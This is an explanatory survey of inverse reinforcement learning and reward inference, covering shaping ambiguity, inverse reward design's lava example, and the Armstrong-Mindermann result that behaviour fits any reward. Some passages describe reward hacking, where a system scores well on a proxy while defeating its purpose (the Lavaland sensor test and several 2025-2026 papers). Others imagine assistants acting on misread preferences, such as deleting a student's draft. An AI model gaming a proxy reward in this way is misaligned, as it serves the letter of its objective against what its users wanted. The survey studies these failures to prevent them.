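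Cao and colleagues prove that an agent's behaviour in two environments, or under two discount factors, determines its reward function up to an added constant if a condition they call *value-distinguishing* holds. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that identification fails if shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce identical rewards. The condition usually holds when actions have sufficiently varied effects on what happens next. It would fail if a flatmate did all the shopping, so that Alice's order had no effect on tomorrow's kitchen. An observer could then learn which dinner she prefers for each state of the kitchen, but not whether she is happier with a full kitchen, however many discount factors they tried.

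If the condition only barely holds, small errors in the estimated choice probabilities can become large errors in the rewards. The method also requires the person to have the same reward function in both environments. If Alice's tastes changed between an ordinary evening and moving day, the observer would treat evidence about two reward functions as evidence about one.

Cao and colleagues, extending a result by Kim and colleagues, show that an observer can identify a person's reward function up to a constant from behaviour in a single environment, if the person acts over a fixed number of steps. The rewards must not depend on the date, and the observer must know what the final state is worth to the person. The person must also be able to reach every state at some common time, and different sequences of actions must lead to sufficiently different mixtures of states. In Alice's case, two evenings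 are enough if the observer sees many such pairs. On the second evening she considers only dinner. On the first she also considers what each kitchen will be worth to her the next day, so the observer can learn from her orders how she compares kitchens, which a single evening's orders don't show.

Researchers can also restrict the form of the reward. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (2017) trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from an imitator's, and is designed to split the classifier's score into a reward and a potential. Kang shows that this recovers the reward if the reward depends only on the state, the transitions involve no chance, the states are suitably connected and covered by the data, and training reaches its exact optimum. If any one of these conditions fails, the ambiguity returns.

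Alice does not meet the first assumption. Her order alone decides what tomorrow's kitchen will be like, so if her rewards depended only on the kitchen, she would favour groceries equally strongly in both states. But she orders them 62% of the time in one state and 99.6% in the other. From this difference, the observer can at least discover that the assumption is wrong, which isn't possible with an anchor.

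### When the ambiguity matters

Whether any of this is worth the trouble depends on what one wants the reward function for. Skalse and colleagues turn this into a test. With f(R) again standing for everything that the data would reveal about R, let g(R) be what someone later wants to compute from the reward function, such as a best policy. The data are good enough if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

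for all reward functions R₁ and R₂. Reward functions that the data can't separate must then give the same answer to the question at hand.

Some kinds of data reveal much more about a person's rewards than others. Suppose a person compares short stretches of behaviour, down to single steps, and makes mistakes exactly as the Boltzmann model predicts. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the reward of every step that can occur. The same comparisons made without error would reveal less, because they would show only how the stretches rank. A ranking is not always enough to decide whether to gamble, for example on a delivery that may not come.

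Mistakes are surprisingly informative, but Skalse and colleagues warn that this result relies heavily on the precise form of the noise. An observer can't use it without knowing how Alice's values lead to her choices, including her mistakes.

They also find that combining data sources helps when each can separate some reward functions that the other can't. But they too suggest collecting data from several environments, because most sources seem to leave similar gaps within a single one.

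Shaping does no harm if the assistant will order dinner in the same kitchen, just as mistaking Alice's 6 for a 7 does none. The original and shaped rewards agree on how much she would lose by living on burgers. If the kitchen starts empty, ordering a burger every night is worth 6 under either set of rewards, 1 less than the best policy. If it starts full, she loses 6 points compared with the best policy under either set. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that, in general, every reward function that fits the behaviour gives the same difference in value between any two policies. One can also predict from the same data what a person would do if some options were removed from the menu. These results hold only if the transitions and the discount factor stay the same.

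Suppose that Alice's fridge breaks, so groceries spoil before the next evening and her kitchen is always empty. With the original rewards, the assistant would compare 1 for toast with 3 for a burger and order burgers. An assistant that had learned the shaped rewards would compare 4 with 3 and keep ordering groceries, so Alice would eat toast every night. Three of those 4 points stood for the full kitchen she would have had the next day. Ng, Harada and Russell's shaping is safe in every environment as long as one recalculates the potential for the state that actually follows, but the assistant can't do this if it has learned only the total.

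Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for rewards that depend on the next state. Even if a learned reward fits the old behaviour perfectly, the expected reward it gives can be any number where the new transitions differ from the old ones. Suppose again that one delivery in five fails and that toast is worth 1 to Alice whether or not the groceries arrive. She would behave the same way if toast were worth 0 on nights when they arrive and 5 on nights when they don't, because 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 1. If the assistant had learned those values and the grocer then started to fail nine times in ten, it would credit each attempt with 4.5 points on average, although Alice still got only 1. The 5 could be replaced by any other number, as long as the 0 were adjusted to keep the original average at 1.

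This matters a great deal to economists, who often want to know people's preferences in order to predict what would happen in new circumstances. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the highest taxes on new cars in the world. A 2022 study estimated Danish drivers' preferences under that tax, then calculated the effects of cutting it while raising the tax on petrol. It found that most people would be better off, the government would collect more revenue and CO₂ emissions would fall. Because the tax had hardly varied, past behaviour provided little direct evidence of how drivers would respond to the change. Such a forecast has to rely partly on assumptions like the anchor, which observations under the old tax cannot fully test.

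An application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust believe is the largest published looks safer in this respect. It estimated travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and used those estimates to recommend routes, which improved route quality by 16 to 24%. The recommendations presumably covered much the same roads as the trips.

### Limited data and rewards that change

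The theorems above assume that the observer knows the choice probabilities exactly. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies what happens with a limited number of demonstrations. It extends the identification results to continuous states and actions, and shows that when the reward is a weighted sum of given features, the squared error in the weights shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. But its error measure ignores differences between reward functions that don't affect behaviour. More demonstrations of the same kind can't distinguish rewards that differ only by shaping, though they do make the observer more certain of what the behaviour can show.

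If the reward function can also change over time, the observer needs a potential for every state at every date and can no longer use behaviour near a deadline to learn about earlier rewards. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, choose among the candidate rewards by assuming that changes are rare. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step for as long as a single reward function can explain the behaviour, then records a change and starts again from there. They prove that this finds an explanation with the fewest possible changes. They also propose assuming that the rewards at all dates are mixtures of a few common features. In a simulated grid, rewards learned in this way predicted behaviour better than those from two earlier methods after the researchers added barriers or "sticky" squares.

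Looking for the fewest changes resembles Stigler and Becker's policy of explaining behaviour with stable tastes wherever possible. It is a reasonable way to begin, but it favours the conclusion that someone's preferences have not changed. Shehab and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated agents whose reward functions changed five times in 50 steps. It found all five changes when given either the exact choice probabilities or 8 million recorded runs. With a million runs it found 3.5 on average, and with 200,000 it found 1.1. It never reported more changes than there were. An observer who used this method on too little data would conclude that the agent's preferences were steadier than they were.

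## Reading a designer's stated reward as evidence, from 2017

A person can write down a reward function instead of having it inferred from their behaviour. Engineers who build robots often do this, and the robot then maximizes whatever they wrote. But people write reward functions with particular situations in mind, and the robot then applies them in others.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, describe an engineer whose robot has to drive to a target. She expects it to encounter grass and dirt paths, so she writes a reward function that favours short routes and prefers dirt to grass. When the robot encounters lava, it may drive straight in, because she never thought about lava and her reward function has no sensible value for it.

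"Inverse Reward Design" proposes that a robot treat the reward function its designer wrote, the proxy reward, as evidence about what she wanted, and that it consider where she tested that function. If her test maps had no lava, adding a heavy penalty for lava would not have changed how the robot drove, so she had no occasion to notice that the penalty was missing. People interpret speech in a similar way. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that some are not, because the speaker could have said "all".

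### How probable is a given proxy?

The method describes a route by its *features*, such as the number of squares of each terrain that it crosses. A reward function is a list of weights, one for each feature, and the reward for a route is the sum of each weight times its feature, written w·φ. Let w\* be the weights the engineer really wants, w̃ the weights she writes down, and M̃ the training environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that

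P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × E[w\*·φ(ξ)]),

where ξ is the route the robot takes in M̃ when it follows w̃. To score a proxy, then, one lets the robot follow it on the training map and values the resulting route by the true reward. The higher the value, the more likely the engineer is to have written that proxy. This is the Boltzmann formula again, with reward functions as the options, and β now measures how good she is at designing them.

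The robot starts with a *prior*, P(w), which is its belief about the true weights before it sees the proxy. Bayes' rule turns this into a *posterior*, its belief afterwards:

P(w\* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ̃) / Z(w).

φ̃ stands for the average features of the routes that w̃ produces in training. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every proxy the engineer might have written. Without Z(w), the robot would favour any reward function that scored every route highly. If a candidate w gives every route 100 extra points, the numerator and Z(w) both grow by a factor of exp(100β), so the extra factors cancel.

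Z(w) is hard to compute because each term requires the robot to plan how it would drive if the engineer had written that term's proxy. There may be infinitely many proxies, and the robot needs a new sum for each candidate w. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. One draws a limited number of proxies at random, plans a route for each and adds up the results, including the result for w itself.

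The other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over routes, raised to the power β. This is equivalent to treating the proxy's route as if the engineer had demonstrated it β times, then running inverse reinforcement learning on those demonstrations. A higher β means the robot assumes she is a more reliable designer, so it treats her proxy as a larger number of demonstrations. A written reward function therefore leaves the same kind of ambiguity as demonstrations do.

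### The lava example in numbers

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for each dirt square it crosses, and the training map has two routes to the target, one over four squares of dirt and the other over two squares of grass. The engineer is choosing between two proxies, which weight grass at −3 and −1. Both give lava a weight of 0 because she hasn't thought of it. She chooses the −3 proxy, and her robot takes the dirt route.

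If her true weight for grass is −3, the dirt route is worth −4 to her and the grass route −6. With β = 1, she writes the proxy that leads to the dirt route with probability e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶), about 88%. If her true weight is −1, the grass route is worth −2, and the probability falls to 12%. After seeing that proxy, a robot that began with even odds between the two weights is 88% sure that the true weight is −3.

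The robot also starts with even odds that lava's true value is 0 or −10. Neither training route crosses lava, so her proxy was equally probable in either case. The odds therefore stay at 50/50, even though she wrote 0 for lava.

Now the robot faces a new map. A short route crosses two squares of dirt and one of lava, and a detour crosses only dirt. The short route is worth −2 if lava is harmless and −12 if it isn't. The route the robot chooses depends on how it plans.

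| Length of the detour | Literal planner (short route = −2) | Expected-value planner (short route = −7) | Worst-case planner (short route = −12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 squares | crosses lava | takes detour | takes detour |
| 9 squares | crosses lava | crosses lava | takes detour |
| 13 squares | crosses lava | crosses lava | crosses lava |

The literal planner optimizes the proxy reward as written. The expected-value planner averages over the posterior, so it behaves as if it were certain that lava carries a penalty of 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted the uncertainty itself to affect behaviour. Their *risk-averse* planner draws a set of reward functions from the posterior, scores each route by whichever function gives it the lowest reward, and chooses the route with the highest score. It accepts a longer detour than the others, but not an unlimited one.

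The robot's caution depends on its prior, which already included the possibility that lava has a reward of −10. The engineer's proxy did not rule this out. If the prior had included only 0 and −1, the robot would have driven into the lava. A robot that avoids the unfamiliar will also miss good things, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that theirs would avoid an unexpected pot of gold.

A worst-case planner has a stranger weakness, which the paper discusses in an appendix. Adding a constant to a single reward function doesn't change which route is best, but the robot is comparing several reward functions, and each may receive a different constant. With the 9-square detour, if we measure rewards relative to the detour, the detour is worth 0 and the short route is worth either 7 or −3, so the planner takes the detour. If we measure them relative to the short route, that route is worth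 0 and the detour is worth either −7 or 3, so the planner drives through the lava, even though the engineer's wishes and the robot's beliefs haven't changed.

The robot therefore needs a reference point, which the proxy doesn't supply. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three, and the average features of the training routes worked best in their preliminary runs. They suspected this was because the test maps were so similar to the training maps, and they expected the right choice to vary with the situation.

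### The Lavaland experiments

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The experiment compared robots that used inverse reward design and risk-averse planning with one that maximized the proxy reward literally, based on the share of runs in which each robot entered a lava square.

In two proof-of-concept conditions, the robot received clean labels for the terrain. One tested for side effects by leaving lava out of training, though the robot had a label for it. The other tested for *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well on the proxy in a way that defeats its purpose. The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but in the test one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. A literal robot might head for the lava if its proxy relied on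 the wrong sensor. A robot using inverse reward design could work out that the engineer might equally have meant either sensor, and it went to a target on which both agreed. In both conditions, robots using the method entered lava less often than the literal one.

In two harder conditions, the robot received no terrain labels, only 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. Nothing marked lava as a separate terrain. The proxy reward was meant to be 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, the researchers fitted the proxy directly to the numbers from 1,000 examples, and the results were much like those with labels. In the other, a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. All the robots did worse in this version, partly because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as the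 target.

These results show that the method can work when a designer forgets something completely. The main comparison didn't include a robot that averaged over the posterior, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the posterior and how much from the cautious planner. The designer was also simulated. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a simple model of her errors and left tests with real people and the study of systematic mistakes to later work.

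### Asking the designer for more

A single proxy reward function mostly shows which behaviour the designer thinks is best in training. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this limit with a program that buys plane tickets. Its user would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward function until the program picks a $7 nonstop daytime flight, but she never notices that she forgot to penalize overnight flights, and the program later buys one.

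With their method, she chooses between reward functions that would each lead to a worse flight than the $7 one. One would buy an $8 daytime flight and the other a $6 overnight flight. She picks the first, and the program infers that she would pay at least $2 more to fly by day. A perfect designer who picks the best of ten proxies gives one of 10 possible answers, but comparing them in pairs could reveal her full ranking, which is one of 3,628,800 possible orderings. In tests with simulated users, after as few as five questions, small random questions led to better choices in new environments than repeated use of the original method did.

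This does not help determine how much weight to give lava. Mindermann and colleagues say they can't infer the weight of a feature that is absent from training, because every reward function they ask about is used to plan a route on the same lava-free map.

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate proxy reward for each of several environments. The robot multiplies the probabilities of these proxies to obtain a posterior over a single true reward. In studies with 30 people on a grid task and 60 on a robot-arm task, this took 51.4% less time on average than writing one reward function for all the environments. It also led to 69.8% less *regret*, the true reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour. The advantage was clearest when each environment contained some of the relevant features but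 not all. However, the researchers showed participants a route and asked them to write a reward function that would produce it, so the participants were not expressing their own wishes.

A robot can also search for situations that its designer hasn't foreseen. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), a simulated self-driving car proposed new road layouts and asked the designer to revise her reward function for them. It chose the layouts where it would learn most from her answer. Some of these looked easy, such as a rather empty road with two other cars, where the current reward function led to a crash. In a study with 14 robotics experts, the resulting reward functions led to fewer violations of basic driving rules than those designed on random or obviously difficult layouts. The engineer's robot could learn about lava this way if its simulator could generate layouts containing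 lava.

If the training simulator leaves out features the robot will meet in use, the robot has to learn about them after it starts work. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) has the robot collect the environments it meets in use and ask about them in batches, while a risk-averse planner keeps it away from whatever it is still unsure of. In simulation, the robot adapted quickly to features that first appeared after training.

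### The idea in 2025 and 2026

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies the same distinction to language models, treating a user's prompt as the proxy reward and what the user has in mind as the true one. The gap between them includes requirements the user never stated and options they rejected without recording why. An assistant can therefore follow the prompt exactly and still miss what the user wanted, as the robot did with lava.

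*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reproduces the lava choice with a demonstration in place of a written reward. After one demonstration, a learner has to decide whether to cross a tile of unknown value or go round it. Its average estimate is 8.0 for crossing and 5.2 for going round, so it crosses. If it subtracts two standard deviations to allow for uncertainty, the estimate for crossing falls to 2.7 and the learner goes round.

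Other papers keep the proxy and try to limit the damage without a full posterior. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) weakens learning where the proxy is likely to be badly wrong, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calibrates how strongly a model relies on an imperfect proxy when selecting answers. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects a single proxy by asking people which behaviour they prefer. It avoids Bayesian priors because people may find them hard to supply. This difficulty is a serious practical objection to inverse reward design, since the robot avoided the lava only because someone had given it a prior that included −10.

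Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a more general reason not to treat a proxy as final. They prove that, under certain conditions, a very capable agent can safely maximize a reward function fixed in advance only if that function contains an enormous amount of information about the true one. The designer has to identify a safe outcome and enough alternatives in case the agent can't achieve it. For an AI that maintains a company's software, they suggest this could mean identifying millions or billions of outcomes, each requiring perhaps terabytes of information. Their main theorem makes the strong assumption that knowing how good one outcome is gives the agent no information about any other, though they argue that a limited ability to generalize wouldn't help much. They suggest the agent should keep updating its proxy as it works.

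### If the designer changes her mind

All of these methods are designed to find one true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't discuss what happens when that reward changes, so what follows is an inference from their equations.

The true weights w\* have no time index. When an engineer writes a proxy in January, the posterior describes what she wanted in January. If she wants something else by June and hasn't said so, the robot will keep acting on her January preferences, with no more doubt about them than it had at the start.

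If she does say so, the result can be worse. Suppose Alice writes a reward function for her dinner assistant in January, when she values a home-cooked dinner at 3, toast at 1 and a burger at 0. She writes another in June, when she values the burger at 3 and the home-cooked dinner at 0. Each reward function is a proxy that leads to the dinner she likes best at the time. The assistant considers only these two sets of values and starts by treating them as equally likely. If it combines the proxies as Ratner and colleagues do, the second cancels the first and the two sets end up equally likely again, as they did when Alice chose ten home-cooked dinners and then ten burgers.

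The robot's even odds on lava reflected ignorance, whereas Alice has stated both of her preferences clearly. An expected-value planner would value burgers and home cooking equally, at 1.5 each. Because either could be worth 0 while toast is always worth 1, a worst-case planner would serve toast every night, which Alice wouldn't have chosen in January or in June.

One can repair the inference by letting the true reward change over time and treating each proxy as evidence only about the reward when Alice wrote it. With β = 1, the assistant would then be 95% sure that she preferred home cooking in January and 95% sure that she preferred burgers in June. Both conclusions are sensible, but inverse reward design does not specify how the planner should choose between the two preferences or combine them. One possible rule is to always use the January preference, and Carroll and colleagues examine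 this rule among their candidate objectives. An assistant that never receives a second proxy follows it by default, without anyone having argued that earlier preferences should take priority.

The method can still help with part of the problem, because it accounts for which situations a person had in mind. If Alice was thinking of ordinary weeknights when she asked her assistant to refuse unhealthy food, her request is weak evidence of what she wants on her birthday, and a birthday burger may not conflict with it. But in Carroll and colleagues' story she foresaw the later request, so reading the first one in context makes it stronger evidence of what she wanted when she made it. The assistant still can't tell from that context whether to obey the first request now.

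Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to be the key to using the posterior well. Asking the engineer about lava works if her wishes are stable, because the robot learns from her answer what she would have wanted all along. Likewise, He and Dragan treat every revised reward function they ask for as further evidence about the same true reward. But a designer may revise because she has noticed a mistake or because she now wants something different, and the revised weights could be identical in the two cases. If the assistant asks Alice about burgers in June, it will learn what she wants in June, and it must then decide how much weight to give her answer relative to what she wrote in January.

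## Why a fallible agent's behaviour fits any reward, from 2017

The methods described so far assume that people choose well, or that they make mistakes in a way the observer already understands. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano dropped that assumption and imagined having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to use this table to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thought this problem was still wide open, even for someone making fairly simple decisions in a toy world.

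A perfect model of how Alice orders dinner would order exactly what she orders, including the burgers she regrets, so better prediction doesn't solve the problem. To do better than Alice, an assistant has to know which of her orders are mistakes, and the table doesn't show this. Christiano therefore called the model of a person's errors "the main affair". He thought a simple error model was good enough for driving from one place to another, where people act more or less rationally, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. He also doubted that science would find a suitable goal in the brain. If there is a principled answer to what the brain optimizes, he thought it was most likely something like reproductive success, which isn't the goal Alice wants her assistant to pursue.

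### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a formal version of this worry in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and p is the planner that turns it into a policy. The planner includes all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair is *compatible* with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the observer already knows the person's whole policy and the environment, so watching for longer would add nothing.

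The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. So if we know nothing about a person's planner, their behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function.

Suppose Alice orders a burger every night. Armstrong and Mindermann give a recipe for three *degenerate* pairs that fit any policy, and in her case they look like this:

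| Planner | Reward for a burger | Reward for any other dinner | How Alice chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| greedy | 1 | 0 | takes the highest immediate reward |
| anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | takes the lowest immediate reward |
| indifferent | 0 | 0 | orders a burger whatever she values |

An assistant that believed the first row would keep supplying Alice with burgers. If it believed the second, it would do whatever it could to keep burgers away from her, and if it believed the third, it would have no reason to prefer one dinner to another. A fourth explanation, that Alice would be better off cooking but thinks only about tonight, would seem more sensible to most people, but all four fit her orders perfectly.

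Potential shaping caused a milder ambiguity, which an observer who knew how Alice planned could resolve by watching her in a second environment. That doesn't work here, because the indifferent planner is only a list of what Alice does. If she does something new on the night before she moves out, the list can include that too.

Armstrong and Mindermann also state how badly an assistant could do, using a result that Everitt and colleagues had proved for corrupted reward signals. Let Reg(π, R) be the regret of policy π under the reward function R. Then for any policy π that the assistant follows,

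max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

There is always some reward function under which the assistant's regret is at least half the worst regret possible. If the assistant orders a single dinner, either groceries or a burger, with rewards between −1 and 1, the worst possible regret is 2, from ordering the dinner worth −1 when the other was worth 1. An assistant that always orders burgers could incur all of that regret. One that tosses a coin has an expected regret of at most 1, and no other policy can guarantee less. This is a worst-case bound, not an estimate of how likely a bad outcome is.

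### Why simplicity doesn't help

Infinitely many theories fit any set of data, so scientists face a similar difficulty, and they usually choose the simplest theory. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is an argument that choosing the simplest explanation won't work for preferences. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something.

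No compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself, because applying p to R gives the policy. The degenerate pairs are only slightly more complex than the policy, so they are among the simplest that fit. The greedy pair, for example, consists of the policy's program plus a short instruction to give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and then choose the highest reward. A sensible account of Alice has to include more information, such as which of her orders are mistakes and how bad each mistake is for her.

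Suppose the shortest description of everything Alice would do takes a million bits, and that describing the greedy pair takes 100 bits more than that and the sensible pair 1,000 bits more. A common way to favour simplicity is to halve an explanation's probability for each extra bit. The greedy pair would then start out 2⁹⁰⁰ times as probable as the sensible one, and no observation of Alice could change those odds, because both pairs predict the same behaviour.

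A serious problem would remain even if we ruled out the degenerate pairs. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with R what p does with −R. Then (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour as (p, R), because the two minus signs cancel. Suppose Alice plans well, has the original rewards of 1, 6, 3 and 3, and orders groceries every night. We could equally describe her as making the worst possible choices for rewards of −1, −6, −3 and −3. Over three evenings, starting with an empty kitchen, an assistant that maximized those negative rewards would order groceries, let them go off while she ate a burger, then order groceries again. Alice would get 5 points instead of 13.

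The two descriptions are about equally complex because a short instruction turns either one into the other. For example, a program that finds the lowest number is about as long as one that finds the highest.

Other measures of simplicity don't help much. Armstrong and Mindermann show that adding a program's running time to its length still leaves the indifferent pair among the simplest, and the other two as well if planners can read a reward function's code. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails because each degenerate pair has one trivially simple part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but a combination that uses the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the rest could still meet that requirement.

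### How strong is the argument?

Complexity depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible account of Alice is the single symbol 0. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which it takes at most c extra symbols to turn any compatible pair into a degenerate or negated one. They leave the size of c to intuition. Ordinary programming languages probably qualify, since finding the highest number in a list takes only a short loop. The sensible pair might be the shortest in a language with the human idea of a mistake built in, but choosing that language for that reason would be a normative assumption.

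The argument is also only partly proved. For a reasonable language, Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest and that negating a pair changes its complexity by at most c. But they don't prove which of the two is longer, and even a small difference can matter. If the negated pair were ten bits longer, halving the probability for each extra bit would make the right sign about 1,000 times as likely as the wrong one.

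The paper conjectures that the sensible pair is clearly more complex than the degenerate ones, and supports this with informal arguments. Irrelevant numbers that people have just seen, such as the last digits of their social security number, affect how much they pay for goods, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to include the size of every such bias. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, and thousands of years of thinking about rationality haven't produced a simple rule for separating wants from errors.

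NeurIPS (2018), a machine-learning conference, published reviews of an earlier draft alongside the paper, and the reviewers were divided on this point. One thought the simplicity result was the important contribution but relied on a strong assumption about complexity that the paper didn't justify. This reviewer raised the paper's score after reading the reply to the reviews. Another reviewer complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without any experiment involving humans.

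Some readers have also objected that the sensible pair could be enormously complex and still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour, if the brain works by running a planner on a reward function. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, since one would have to build them from that program. This objection seems fair against the informal arguments, which show that the sensible pair is complex but don't quite show that a simpler pair would produce the same behaviour. But it applies only if the brain has such a structure. Christiano thought human decisions came from a messy collection of interacting processes. If so, the shortest program might have dozens of parts, and someone would have to decide which were wants and which were errors.

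People do infer each other's preferences, and they often agree. Most of us would say that a chess player who blunders wanted to win. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to humans too, so people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and they can't have learned these from behaviour alone. This suggests giving a machine the same assumptions, but people share them only up to a point. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. If a machine learned from such people what counts as a mistake, what it learned would depend partly on who they were and how the question was put to them.

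Evidence from inside the agent can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who has a very strong hand and calls a confident bet from her opponent, Bob. She may want his money and think she will probably win because of her cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and think he will probably win because he seems confident. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. If we could read her decision procedure, we could see whether she had relied on the cards or on Bob's manner. But we would need to know what each variable in the procedure represented, which is much harder to find out for a brain than for a program with helpful labels.

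### Learning biases and rewards together

Researchers have tried assuming a few things about the planner and learning the rest. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that considers many possible people, who differ in their preferences, their beliefs, how noisily they choose and how steeply they discount the future. Like Strotz's chooser, some of these people give in when a treat is close. The *naive* ones don't expect to give in, while the *sophisticated* ones expect it and plan around it. The program then uses Bayes' rule to work out which of these people would have produced the observed behaviour.

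In the main example, someone walks through a small town to find lunch on three occasions. Twice they end up at a doughnut shop, and once they take a detour and eat at a vegetarian café. A learner that allows only for random mistakes infers that the person prefers doughnuts. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that they prefer the café, because avoiding the doughnut shop makes sense for someone who wants to eat at the café and knows they are easily tempted.

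Evans and colleagues also showed the three trips to 50 people, of whom 54% thought the walker preferred the café. That is close to the program's figure, but also within the margin of error of an even split. In another experiment, 120 people who had already seen the walker choose the café gave their highest ratings to explanations that involved temptation. A third group, who had no such background and didn't know what the walker knew, more often suggested a simple preference or a false belief, such as not realizing that a nearer doughnut shop was open. The program also ranked these explanations above temptation.

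The program avoids the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem describes because it considers only a short list of planners, none of which is designed to produce bad outcomes. It also assumes that the walker's real preferences are the ones they would have without discounting, so giving in to a doughnut counts as a lapse by definition. Most people would probably accept that assumption for doughnuts. Evans and colleagues tested their program against human judgement and said that finding another standard was a priority.

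In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's biases without starting from a list of them. Their example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A learner with the wrong theory of the student's bias might conclude that the student enjoys writing all night, and delete the draft so that the student can do it again.

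Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the planner. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This doesn't distinguish someone who maximizes R from someone who minimizes −R, so they needed one of two further assumptions. In one version, they assumed that the learner already knew what the person wanted in some of the tasks. In the other, they assumed that the person was close to optimal, so they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

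They tested both versions on 12 simulated demonstrators in small grid worlds. Some were short-sighted, some were over- or underconfident, some gave in to temptation, and half also chose noisily. The score is the share of the best possible reward that an agent would get by planning well with the inferred rewards.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume the demonstrator is optimal | 67% |
| Assume the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational | 80% |
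| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from a perfect planner | 86% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, with no such start | 3% |

The last two rows differ only in the starting assumption that the person is nearly rational, and almost all of the score depends on it. Yet when the demonstrator was faultless, the network without that assumption predicted the demonstrator's moves in new grids better, getting 72% right against 64%. The result illustrates Christiano's point, because the better predictor had learned almost nothing useful about what the demonstrator wanted.

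Shah and colleagues were rather discouraged by their results. With a faultless demonstrator, an exact planning algorithm scored 98% and the learned planners about 87%, so the neural network's imprecision seemed to lower the score more than its flexibility raised it. But the same algorithm averaged only 72% over all 12 demonstrators, and scored below 9% on two of the noisy ones. A learned model is therefore safer when nobody knows which exact model is right, though the right exact model does better. These tests were simulated, so the researchers could check the answers against rewards they had chosen themselves, which nobody can do with a real person.

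### When the behaviour changes

Now suppose Alice, who has cooked for months, comes home from a holiday to an empty kitchen and orders a burger on each of the next three nights. Her tastes may have changed, so that a burger is now worth 8 to her. She may have the same tastes but be too tired to think beyond tonight, so she compares 3 with 1. She may have heard that the grocer now fails to deliver nine times in ten, which would make burgers the best choice even if her tastes were the same and she planned carefully. Or the burger place may be new, and she may still be finding out how much she likes it.

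Each explanation calls for a different response. If Alice's tastes have changed, an assistant might order her burgers. If she is tired, it might order groceries. If she wrongly thinks the grocer is unreliable, it could tell her that he is reliable, and if she is undecided, it could leave her alone until she has made up her mind.

If these four are the only possibilities, experiments can help to separate them. With a full fridge, the tired Alice would cook, because 6 is more than 3, while the Alice with new tastes would still order a burger. But Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also covers change, since the state can include the date. We can explain every shift in a person's behaviour by changes in their planner, keeping the reward function constant as Stigler and Becker did with tastes, or by changes in their rewards, keeping the planner constant.

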